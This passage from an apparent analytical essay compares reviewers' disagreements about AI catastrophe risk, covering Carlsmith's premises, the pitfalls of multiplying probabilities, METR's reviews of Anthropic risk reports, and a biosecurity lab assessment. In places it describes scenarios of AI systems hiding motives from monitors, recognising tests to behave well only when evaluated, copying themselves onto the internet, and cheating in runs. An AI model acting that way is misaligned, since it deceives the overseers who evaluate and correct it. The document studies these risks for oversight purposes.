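Open Philanthropy also commissioned forecasts about artificial general intelligence. The May 2023 medians were 12% for AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. The forecasters gave a 6% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, loss of control over it would destroy humanity or drastically curtail its future by 2200. That is much higher than their 1% for Carlsmith's argument, but it covers another 130 years and doesn't require the disaster to follow his six steps. Their 40% for AGI by 2070 is harder to reconcile with their 80% for APS systems. The two are compatible because an APS system needs to beat people only at certain powerful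 tasks, and Carlsmith's premise requires only that building one be feasible, but the gap is large for those differences to explain.

### Where the superforecasters disagreed with one another

Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. Working alone, the forecasters gave totals from 0.000002% to 15%, excluding one answer of 0%. The highest total is about 7.5 million times the lowest, so choosing people for their forecasting record did not produce a narrower range than Open Philanthropy got from philosophers and AI researchers.

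The divergence share, the part of the spread in product estimates due to one premise, shows where the superforecasters disagreed. Eighteen of the 21 superforecasters gave a usable number above zero for every premise. Of the other three, one skipped a premise, one put disempowerment at 0%, and one gave two sets of answers for two definitions of "strategic awareness".

| Premise | Eight earlier reviewers | 18 superforecasters | 16 superforecasters, without the two lowest |
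|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 20% | 1% | 2% |
| Incentives | 2% | −1% | 1% |
| Alignment difficulty | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| High-impact failures | 17% | 42% | 27% |
| Disempowerment | 25% | 34% | 39% |
| Catastrophe | 11% | 22% | 14% |

The last three premises account for 98% of the spread among the 18 superforecasters, compared with 53% among the eight earlier reviewers. Two superforecasters raise the 98% figure considerably. One was certain that incentives would be strong and alignment hard, but gave high-impact failures a probability of one in 100,000. The other gave one in a thousand to both disempowerment and catastrophe. The share is still 80% without these two, and 71% without the next-lowest forecaster as well. The superforecasters therefore disagreed with one another about the same steps on which, as a group, they disagreed with Carlsmith.

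Timelines hardly affected the superforecasters' overall risk estimates, although their answers on timelines ranged from 5% to 90%. Forecasters who expected APS systems early were often very doubtful about a later step in the argument, so their overall estimates were no higher on average.

The AI experts and non-experts differed most on the catastrophe premise. The median expert gave it 20%, and the median non-expert about 97%. This premise is largely a question of value. Someone who thinks a civilisation run by AIs could be good might reasonably answer 20%, and a record of predicting elections or oil prices doesn't make either answer more trustworthy. But some people may have answered low because they forgot to assume the earlier steps were true, as Anonymous 2 probably did.

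### Why difficult alignment need not mean disaster

The experts were also more pessimistic than the non-experts about alignment (a median of 65% against 40%) but more optimistic about high-impact failures (13.5% against 40%). That combination can look odd, since misaligned systems are supposed to cause the damage.

At a workshop on Carlsmith's premises, participants pointed out that the alignment premise could be true while some careful developers still built safe systems, which might then help defend people against the unsafe ones. Warning shots might also provoke a strong response. A reviewer has to consider all these scenarios, as well as ones where a dangerous system appears without warning, and average the chance of a trillion dollars of damage across them. The participants found this hard, and some wondered whether money spent on defence counted towards the trillion.

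The low figures for disempowerment also require believing that people would usually recover even from damage on that scale. Aschenbrenner believed this too in his review for Open Philanthropy, partly because he doubted that people would give AIs control of opposing armies. Carlsmith replied that AIs would take much of their power without anyone giving it to them. A system that copied itself onto the internet and quietly made money might never be caught, and would become one more problem that the world lived with. The two disagree about whether small losses of control get corrected or accumulate.

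### How multiplying could push an estimate down

Some critics think any argument split into many steps will produce too low a probability. They call this the multiple-stage fallacy and often cite Nate Silver's 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of becoming the Republican presidential nominee. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination. One surprising result can't show that 2% was wrong, but the method has an obvious potential flaw.

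Once Trump had survived three stages, Silver would have had good reason to think he had misjudged Trump's appeal, and so to raise the probabilities for the other three. A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. Each of three steps towards disaster has a 90% chance in the dangerous world and a 10% chance in the safe one. Before anything happens, each step has a probability of 50%, and multiplying those gives 12.5%. The correct answer is

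0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

If the first step happens, the world is probably the dangerous one, and the probability of the second rises to 82%. If the second happens too, the probability of the third is 89%. Multiplying 50%, 82% and 89% gives the correct 36.5%. So the formula works only if the reviewer notices how much each step should change their estimate of the next.

Another possible cause is reluctance to give extreme probabilities. If the evidence supports 98% for each of six premises, their product is 89%. A cautious reviewer who answers 85% to each gets 38%. But the same caution can also raise an estimate. Someone who says 2% for one premise when the evidence supports 0.1% makes the product twenty times too large.

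The superforecasters seem to have been willing to give extreme probabilities. Twenty of their answers on the premises were 95% or higher, and at least eleven were 1% or lower.

The premises may also leave out some routes to disaster. The workshop participants discussed a system that seems aligned and gains power by entirely legal means, and a quiet coup through manipulation and economic pressure. Neither would have to cause a trillion dollars of damage. Lifland's probabilities for the premises multiplied to 30%, but he put existential catastrophe from AI by any route at 35% to 40%. Carlsmith allowed only another percentage point or two for other routes. A commenter on his *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* objected that a total of about 5% meant being about 95% confident that no such catastrophe would happen by 2070.

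### Did this happen to the reviewers?

Among the earlier reviewers, Garfinkel's answers multiplied to 0.4%, though he had expected a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's answers multiplied to 44%, but his direct estimate was 65%. Multiplying gave the lower number in both cases, by a factor of about five for Garfinkel and one and a half for Kokotajlo.

Good Judgment added a question warning its forecasters that they might fail to condition on earlier premises or might avoid extreme numbers. It then asked them whether multiplying their probabilities for the premises gave a significantly different answer from estimating the probability of catastrophe directly, and in which direction.

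Seventeen forecasters gave a single set of premise probabilities and an exact total. For 13 of them, the total equals the product of those probabilities, allowing for rounding. This match is only weak evidence that splitting the argument had no effect, since they may have multiplied first and then seen no reason to change the result. Experienced forecasters like to use quantitative models, according to Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future*.

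Three of the other four gave a total above their product, and one gave a total below it. One non-expert had a product of 2.8% and gave a total of 5%, while another had a product of 16% and gave a total of 12%. The other two were AI experts, and their totals were much further from their products. One gave a total of 5%, about 700 times the product of 0.007%. The other gave a total of 15% and had a product of 0.4%.

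Neither expert's figures are consistent as answers about Carlsmith's argument. The forecaster who answered 5% gave the first five premises a combined probability of only 0.12%, so the total is too high even if every case of disempowerment counts as a catastrophe. This forecaster may have been thinking of other routes to catastrophe, or may have answered the later questions without assuming the earlier steps, which is the error that critics of multiplying describe.

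Apart from these two cases, the corrections are small compared with the spread. A factor of five matters a lot when deciding whether a risk is 0.4% or 2%, but it can explain very little of a disagreement by a factor of several million.

### What experiments on unpacking found

A gap between a direct estimate and a product doesn't show which number is better, and psychologists have found errors in both directions.

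Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. The average answer was 58%. They asked others about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and the average answers added up to 73%. Unpacking an event into the different ways it can happen usually raises its judged probability, because people think of possibilities they would have overlooked. But Steven Sloman and colleagues later found that people gave a lower probability when the event was unpacked into unusual examples.

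People are also bad at noticing what a list omits. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to estimate how often each cause in a diagram would keep a car from starting, and people attributed about 8% of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major causes from the diagram, that share should have risen to about 47%, but it rose only to 14%. Reviewers who read a detailed account of one route to AI catastrophe might neglect the other routes in the same way.

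Carlsmith's premises are a different kind of unpacking because they list steps that must all happen. People tend to overestimate the probability of such a sequence when they judge it as a whole. Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between betting that they would draw a red marble from a bag that was half red and betting that they would draw red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the second bet, though it had only a 48% chance of winning. They apparently started from the 90% and didn't reduce it enough.

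If people make the same mistake about AI, some direct estimates are too high and multiplying corrects them. But Bar-Hillel's marbles had known, independent probabilities, so her participants couldn't make the conditioning error that Carlsmith's reviewers might make. Her result gives us reason to doubt that direct estimates are automatically better, but it can't settle whether Kokotajlo should have trusted his 44% or his 65%.

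### Why multiplying medians is misleading

Multiplying the superforecasters' May 2023 medians for each step gives about 0.2%, a fifth of their median total of 1%. A median of products can differ from a product of medians even if everyone reasons perfectly, so we can't conclude from this gap alone that multiplying lowers estimates.

Suppose three forecasters assign probabilities to two premises. The first forecaster gives them 80% and 10%, the second 10% and 80%, and the third 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying the medians gives 4%. But the forecasters' own products are 8%, 8% and 4%, which have a median of 8%.

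The superforecasters' first round shows the opposite gap. Multiplying those medians gives about 0.9%, but the median total was 0.3%. An author therefore shouldn't use the difference between 1% and 0.2% to correct for bias. It is better to compare each reviewer's product with that reviewer's direct estimate.

Medians cause a similar problem in a model that Martin, Chrisman and Englander built on Carlsmith's premises. Users can enter their own probability for each premise or use an earlier reviewer's. The model can also replace each probability with a range based on how much the reviewers disagreed. As the ranges widen around Carlsmith's own answers, the median probability of catastrophe falls from 5% to about 0.75%, so greater uncertainty appears to make people safer.

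Two premises are enough to show why it means nothing of the sort. Suppose the right probability for each is either 10% or 90%, with equal chances, and that the two are independent. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is 25%, which is the same as multiplying 50% by 50%. The mean is the number to use for the overall probability, and in the model it hardly moves as the ranges widen. For any two uncertain quantities x and y,

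E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + Cov(x, y)

where E is the mean. If the covariance is zero, uncertainty about x and y leaves the mean product unchanged. If evidence that makes one premise more likely also makes the other more likely, the covariance is positive and the mean product is higher. The model treats the premises as independent, although its makers think they probably aren't, so it may understate the risk.

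Listing the conditions for survival reverses the illusion. If people survive only if six problems are all solved, wider ranges lower the median chance of survival, so the risk appears to rise.

### Does survival need many things to go right?

Soares thinks Carlsmith's list is the wrong way round, because he sees disaster as the default, avoidable only if many things go right. Someone must learn to build an aligned system before anyone deploys a dangerous one, and must then use it quickly enough to stop others from causing a catastrophe. Listing these requirements makes it natural to multiply the probabilities of success, which leads to a high estimate of the risk.

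Lifland makes a related point with strategy board games, in which players look for "win conditions", positions from which they are fairly confident of winning. For AI, one might be an agreement among the major developers to slow down, with less capable aligned systems monitoring for dangerous ones while researchers work on alignment. Lifland agrees that estimating the probability of disaster should in principle give the same answer as estimating the probability of avoiding it, but he worries that in practice people overlook the number of developers. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying a system that disempowers humanity, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

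For anyone who answers 50% whenever they are unsure, the risk estimate depends heavily on which list they are given. If four steps must all happen for disaster, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If four conditions must all hold for survival, it is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 93.75%.

Neither structure is right in general. If a disaster needs every step, multiplying their probabilities is correct, however many steps there are. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has argued that people might get through without a careful plan. They have survived earlier dangers without first finding a permanent solution, and a list of strict requirements for survival leaves out this possibility. The workshop participants thought Carlsmith's structure leaned towards optimism, but they didn't want to replace it with one that leaned towards pessimism.

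The disagreement is partly about whether one success is enough to protect everyone. A ban on dangerous research is enough if it holds everywhere, but one company's aligned system does little good if a rival deploys a misaligned one that nobody can stop. Reviewers who use either list should say which successes would protect the whole world.

*AI Survival Stories*, a 2025 paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four layers of protection, any one of which is enough to prevent disaster. AI might never become extremely powerful, because of technical barriers or because people ban the research. If it does become extremely powerful, its goals might be harmless, or people might reliably detect and disable systems whose goal is to destroy humanity. The paper multiplies together each layer's probability of failing, given that the earlier layers have failed. If each probability is 50%,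 the chance of disaster is 6.25%.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, objects that someone with no particular information shouldn't give the last layer 50%. People would probably use AI to oversee AI, and that works only if the overseer is aligned. If alignment has failed, this kind of oversight has failed too. Grossi supposes that half of the hope for oversight depends on aligned AI, which reduces the layer's chance of success from 50% to 25%. The risk of disaster becomes

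0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

or half as much again as before. He also counts a research ban as a crude form of oversight that is unavailable once the ban has failed, and this raises the result to 10.4%.

His figures aren't quite consistent. If alignment has an even chance of success and always provides a means of oversight, then oversight by aligned AI must have a probability of at least 50%, but his calculation gives it 25%. His general point still holds. The paper's formula already uses the probability of each failure given the earlier ones, so the mistake would be to estimate 50% without considering what those failures imply. In this example, the conditioning error makes the risk look too low, as critics of Carlsmith's method would expect.

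Grossi is also sceptical of adding a category for survival stories that nobody has thought of. One such layer with a 50% chance of success would halve the original risk of 6.25% to 3.1%. If that layer contained four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk would fall to 0.39%. Nobody knows how many such stories there are, so someone could use the category to justify almost any low estimate. The same objection applies to an unlimited list of unknown requirements for survival, which could push the risk towards 100%.

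The layers can also affect one another in ways that a fixed list doesn't show. Grossi imagines a frightening accident that leads governments to try to ban research on powerful AI. Safety work loses its funding too, but a powerful system still appears eventually, mostly by improving itself. People are then less able to oversee it than if governments had never tried the ban. A reviewer asked to assume that "the ban has failed" would need to know whether governments tried one.

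## What does disagreement look like when reviewers judge claims without giving probabilities?

Most of Carlsmith's reviewers gave a probability for each premise, so readers can calculate where they disagreed. Other reviewers, such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, say whether they accept a claim without giving a probability. The AI company Anthropic has asked METR to review several of its reports on the risks from its Claude models. METR has agreed each time that the risk is low or very low, but its opinion of the supporting arguments has varied much more.

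### How METR graded the first report

In its first such report, a pilot from October 2025, Anthropic (2025) concluded that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible. It defined sabotage risk as the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report covers nine routes to such a catastrophe, including a model deliberately doing poor safety research, and relies throughout on three general claims about Opus 4. Anthropic gave no overall probability because its staff did not think they understood the routes well enough to agree on one.

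METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) grades each claim in three ways. The evidence grade depends on whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left gaps that it could easily fill. The reasoning grade depends on whether the analysis supports the claim and whether Anthropic is suitably confident in it. METR also records whether it agrees with the claim, and because it may use evidence from other sources here, it can agree with a claim that Anthropic's report defends badly.

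METR also ranks its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't change the main conclusion, while a critical issue probably would. The worst issue determines a claim's grade, so one significant issue lowers the grade from "sufficient" to "non-critical".

| Claim about Opus 4 | Reasoning | Evidence | Agreement |
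|---|---|---|---|
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| It can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across interactions | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly agree |

METR agreed outright with the other 13 claims it graded, including the claims that each of the nine routes adds little risk.

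METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic had argued that to hide its motives, Opus 4 would need to work out a strategy without writing it down, and that this was very unlikely. METR thought hiding a motive might take little reasoning, because training could make it a habit, and the model would then show very little sign of deception.

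The same possibility weakened the claim about dangerous goals. That claim relied heavily on behavioural tests, and a model that could recognise a test without writing anything about it might behave well only during tests. Two of the three significant issues in the final review therefore come from one doubt, just as a single fact could make Carlsmith's reviewers disagree about two premises. The third was missing information about how complicated an act of sabotage would have to be. METR still considered hidden motives unlikely, given people's experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, and said the disagreement only slightly reduced its confidence in the conclusion.

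An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic revised its report in response, and the final review lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues. Some of those 12 are new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appear. A reader who sees only the final review will underestimate how much the reviewers objected to at first.

One of METR's questions also led Anthropic to correct a factual claim. Anthropic had first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. Such pressure matters because it can teach a model to leave out incriminating reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

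### What the company's own reviewers added

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team reviewed the same report from inside the company. According to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), both their review and METR's endorsed the assessment of the risk but raised doubts about parts of the argument and evidence. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a co-author of the report said that the internal team disagreed with some of the framing and METR with some of the details.

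The internal team had the same information as the people who wrote the report, and it checked facts and reanalysed many of the results. But Anthropic's staff had misunderstood one another about the pressure on the chain of thought, and they discovered this only because METR asked. An outsider may ask about something that everyone inside assumes a colleague has checked.

The agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be. METR received a draft of the internal review soon after starting work, so it knew what the internal team thought before it finished its own assessment. Both teams also relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had collected. METR tried to check some of this evidence by interviewing employees who hadn't seen the company's answers to its questions. It had interviewed only one by the time it finished, and it noticed no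 substantial inconsistencies.

Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviews but did not accept every concern. They thought more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for consensus.

### More doubts about the next report

In March 2026 METR reviewed a report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again accepts that the risk was very low but not negligible. The verdicts on individual claims were less favourable, as a count across this review and the ones before and after it shows.

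| METR's review | Claims graded | Agree | Mostly agree | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| March 2026, sabotage | 15 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| May 2026, automated research | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The claims differ from one report to the next, so the rows can't be compared directly. Still, METR agreed outright with almost every claim in October and had reservations about six of the 15 claims in March.

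METR's main disagreement in March was about how much Anthropic's alignment tests could detect. METR agreed that the tests had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but it was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from them. It expected the model to recognise that many of the test scenarios were artificial. It also knew of milder misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more. In its own measurements, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not run or checked the two sets in the same way.

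A short calculation shows why this matters. Write D for "the model has dangerous goals" and N for "the tests find nothing". Then

odds(D | N) = odds(D) × P(N | D) / P(N | not D)

Suppose the probability of dangerous goals is 5% before testing, and that a harmless model always passes. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous models, a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing (P(N | D) = 0.1), and a clean result lowers the probability of dangerous goals to about 0.5%. If dangerous models usually recognise the tests and only 20% are caught, a clean result lowers it only to about 4%. Two people can therefore agree about what the tests found and still differ about eightfold on the remaining risk.

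METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence for an upper limit on the model's abilities. Anthropic had relied mainly on a small survey of its staff, which became more important in the next review.

Anthropic told METR privately that one experiment, which tested whether the model could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught. If METR had given a single probability, the changes might have cancelled out, in which case Anthropic would have learned nothing from either.

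METR's review of the February version lists eight significant and fifteen minor issues. After Anthropic revised the report, METR removed two of the significant issues and six of the minor ones. It also said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic couldn't have put that evidence in a report it wrote before releasing the model.

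### Accepting a conclusion on other evidence

METR relied even more on outside evidence in May, when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about automated research. The worry is that an AI system able to do research by itself could bring about dangerous advances very quickly. Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low because Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, which it treated as an early indicator for other fields. Most tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on the survey, which had 16 respondents.

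The survey's most important question was whether modest improvements to the tools around Opus 4.6 could, within three months, let it replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a probability below 50%. Reviewers who put the chance at 45% and reviewers who put it at zero would have chosen the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the risk was very low.

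Five of the 16 participants at first gave a more worrying answer, and Anthropic contacted them to ask what they had meant. Anthropic then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In March METR had understood that all five changed their answers, but while preparing the May review it learned that one had never directly answered the question. METR said it would be more accurate to report that, after the follow-up, 15 participants thought the chance was below 50% and one had not answered directly.

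Anthropic may have been right that some of the five had misread the question. But if a fifth of all the respondents misread it, about one of the five and two of the other eleven did. Contacting only the five would then correct the one mistake that made the model look more capable and leave the two that made it look less capable. METR had no particular reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

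The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers, since one heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR's own trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity led it to doubt that people judge such effects accurately. Given these problems, and because almost a third of the respondents had initially dissented, the survey was weak support for a claim of very low risk.

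METR also questioned a step in the logic, which it marked "uncertain". Anthropic thought that ruling out full automation was enough to consider the risk low. METR replied that AI could already speed up progress enormously by running and analysing every experiment while people chose only the general direction. If so, the conclusion that the risk is low wouldn't follow, even if every researcher in the survey was right that the model couldn't replace them.

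METR nonetheless agreed with the conclusion. It had its own test results, and Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science. METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

### Who reviewed the August 2026 report?

METR also reviewed parts of Anthropic's next Risk Report, which came out in August 2026 and covers four kinds of risk. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment section for METR. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's view as questioning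 the methodology but affirming that the risk was low, the same combination as in May.

METR had much better access for the section on automated research. By then Anthropic had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thinks those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

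Outsiders have little chance of checking this disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers of this assessment mostly have to trust METR, whereas in Carlsmith's reviews they can follow an argument about robots and fire exits and decide who is right.

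The August report also contains a review by Claude of its misalignment assessment. How independent these reviewers are of Anthropic is a separate question from what their verdicts mean.

### What one probability would have hidden

METR thought the evidence in the October 2025 report was strong enough to support the report's conclusion, but found the evidence in the May 2026 report inadequate. If METR had instead answered every request with a single number, and had given 0.1% in October 2025, March 2026 and May 2026, Anthropic could easily have concluded that METR found all three arguments equally good.

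The May verdict combines two probabilities that an author needs to keep apart. Write X for "the model could automate dangerous research", R for the evidence in the report and O for the outside evidence, such as months of uneventful public use. Then

odds(X | R and O) = odds(X | R) × P(O | X and R) / P(O | not X and R)

Suppose the report's evidence alone leaves X at 5%, and that months without any sign of such research would be a tenth as likely if the model could do it as if it couldn't. This outside evidence then lowers the probability to about 0.5%. METR agreed with a figure like the 0.5%, but criticized the report for establishing only something like the 5%.

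The difference matters in practice because nobody has months of public experience with a model on the day it is released. If Anthropic used the same kind of survey to argue that a new, more capable model was safe, the higher figure would apply again, and METR's earlier agreement would not help. METR limited its verdict to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and explicitly excluded the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

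In terms of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula, METR had serious doubts about the argument's soundness in May, but thought catastrophe very unlikely even if the argument failed. An author who hears only "we agree" might reuse the argument where its failure would matter more.

### What verdicts in words hide

Verdicts in words explain reviewers' objections better than probabilities do, but they leave the size of the disagreement unclear. In October 2025 Anthropic called the risk from Opus 4 "very low". METR agreed in one part of its review but called the risk "low" in another. METR may have meant nothing by the difference, but when Anthropic raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, an online commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), treated the change as important news. Without numbers, nobody can tell whether the risk had doubled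 or grown a hundredfold, or whether METR had been closer to the higher rating all along.

Words are also difficult to combine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a claim that severe and pervasive misalignment which nobody has detected is "very unlikely", with four supporting claims. Two call it "unlikely", on the basis of experience with earlier models and of the alignment tests. The other two, about training, call it "somewhat unlikely". Suppose "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%, and that each figure is what someone who began at 50% would believe after seeing only that evidence. If the four bodies of evidence are independent, their odds multiply:

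(15/85)² × (30/70)² ≈ 0.0057

The probability is then about 0.6%, which most people would call very unlikely. If all four claims depend on the same evidence, it stays at about 15%. A reviewer who agrees with all four claims might therefore still reject the conclusion, and the wording doesn't show which calculation Anthropic had in mind.

Similarly, the economist Benjamin Jones declined to give a probability when he reviewed Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on whether AI could cause explosive economic growth. Davidson defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year, fast enough to double the world economy in under three years, and gave it a probability of at least 10% this century. Jones called such growth very unlikely.

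Some people would call a 10% chance very unlikely, and if Jones meant that, the two men might hardly disagree about the probability. If he meant 1%, his estimate was at most a tenth of Davidson's, and if he meant 0.01%, at most a thousandth. Carlsmith's reviews show that this range is realistic. Garfinkel's total of 0.4% and Thorstad's of 0.00002% could both be called "very unlikely", although the first is 20,000 times the second. If all twelve reviewers had answered in words, readers would have missed much of the millionfold spread, and nobody could have worked out how much of it each premise caused.

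A reviewer can have a good reason to refuse to give a probability, since a figure like 2% may suggest a precision that nobody has, but a rough limit is easier to give. Davidson could have asked Jones whether he would put the probability above or below 1%, which would have distinguished a modest disagreement from an enormous one. METR similarly recommended that Anthropic's staff survey add an option for probabilities below 1%, or a blank where people could write any percentage.

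## What happened when biosecurity risk assessments were reviewed?

Assessments of biological laboratories usually include probabilities, so reviewers can check the arithmetic behind them. In one US case, the estimated chance that a laboratory would release a livestock virus fell from about 70% to about 0.1% in two years, and the reviewers didn't believe the lower figure. Two published estimates in a dispute over influenza research differed by several million.

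### The animal-disease laboratory in Kansas

The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility (NBAF) in Manhattan, Kansas, replaces an ageing government laboratory on Plum Island, New York. Its planned research included foot-and-mouth disease, a highly infectious viral disease of cattle, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals. According to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012), the United States had been free of the disease since 1929 and had kept research on the live virus off the mainland since 1937. About 10% of the nation's cattle live within 200 miles of the new site.

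Congress withheld construction money until the Department of Homeland Security had assessed the risk and the National Research Council of the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed the assessment. In 2010 the Department called the risk "extremely low" compared with the risk of the virus arriving from somewhere else. It hadn't estimated that second risk, so the comparison had no basis.

The Department had also estimated the risk of various kinds of escape, but not the total risk over the laboratory's expected life of 50 years. From the Department's figures, the reviewers calculated a nearly 70% chance that a release would infect animals outside, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion, according to the National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Concluding Remarks*. They thought the true risk could well be higher, partly because the Department had ignored the daily cleaning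 of the animal pens.

A lifetime figure of 70% is less startling when converted to a single year. If p is the annual probability and every year is alike, then

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.70

which gives p ≈ 2.4%, or about one in 42. Divided among several escape routes, that becomes a list of small numbers. The Department and its reviewers therefore gave opposite descriptions of the same estimates, and anyone who saw only the descriptions would have thought they disagreed about the laboratory.

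### How 70% became 0.11%

Congress ordered a revised assessment, which the Department delivered in February 2012. It covered 142 events that could lead to a release and put their combined probability at 0.11% over 50 years, or one in 46,000 per year. The estimated annual risk had fallen by a factor of about 1,100. The earlier 70% was the chance of an outbreak, while the 0.11% is the chance of a release, which might infect nothing, so a like-for-like comparison would show a fall at least as large.

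The Department of Homeland Security attributed the low risk to better design, operating plans and response practices. The plans were 15% complete for the 2010 assessment and 65% complete for the 2012 one. The newer plans included backup systems for exhaust air and waste, and containment areas built to withstand tornadoes. The 2012 committee agreed that the more detailed plans might explain some of the reduction.

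The Department also introduced a rule that staff would always wear respirators around infected animals. In 2010, the scenario in which a worker without a respirator carried the virus out had accounted for about half of the 70%. The committee suspected that this was why the Department introduced the rule, since foot-and-mouth laboratories elsewhere generally considered respirators unnecessary. But even perfect respirators couldn't have lowered the risk to the new figure on their own. If two equal and independent scenarios together give 70%, each gives 1 − √0.30, or 45%, so eliminating one still leaves about 400 times the Department's new total.

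Operational risk fell by more than the totals suggest. In 2010 the main risks were mistakes and failures in everyday work, such as a worker carrying out a contaminated object. By 2012 the Department considered earthquakes and tornadoes about 20 times as likely to cause a release as all operational failures together. Operational failures therefore accounted for only about 1/21 of the 0.11%, or roughly one release in 970,000 years. By that estimate, the Department had cut the annual operational risk by a factor of about 23,000.

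### Why the reviewers rejected the new figure

The 2012 committee said the revision was a substantial improvement and its methods were generally suitable, but thought many of the numbers were unjustified.

| Input | What the Department assumed | The committee's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Respirator failure | 2.5% | Too low, and poorly supported |
| Virus present in a spill | One low concentration | At least 100 times too low for the most common work |
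| Human error | In at least one pathway, several times rarer than among similar workers elsewhere | Little justification |
| Links between failures | None | Ignoring them probably makes the risk too low |
| Earthquakes | A type of shaking that mainly affects taller buildings | Makes the hazard about 20 times too high |
| Tornadoes | All available virus escapes above a certain wind speed | Ignores the strength of the building |

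The respirator figure shows how an optimistic input can enter an assessment. The Department took a failure rate of about 25% from a published study and divided it by ten because staff would be required to wear fitted masks. The National Research Council thought this too optimistic for people doing physical work with large animals. The Council's account isn't entirely consistent, since another passage gives the study's failure rate as around 75%. The Department's assumed rate was therefore either a tenth or a thirtieth of the published rate.

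The model multiplied its inputs, so although an error of that size in one input might not matter much, three inputs that were each ten times too low would make the result a thousand times too low. The National Research Council made this point about the assessment as a whole and added that the Department had described its optimistic values as conservative.

Treating failures as independent can have an even bigger effect. Suppose each of two safety systems fails on one occasion in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together once in a million occasions. But if 5% of the first system's failures come from a power cut that also disables the second, both fail together about once in 20,000 occasions, or 50 times as often. Carlsmith's reviewers had to allow for the same kind of dependence between his premises.

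The committee also found a mathematical error in how the Department averaged its uncertainty about the amount of virus. The Department calculated results for a low, a middle and a high value (the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles) and gave them weights of 5%, 90% and 5%. The committee called this ad hoc and inconsistent with the mathematics of probability. Its effect can be large when a quantity might be far above its typical value. Take a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve, with a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of 100. The Department's method gives

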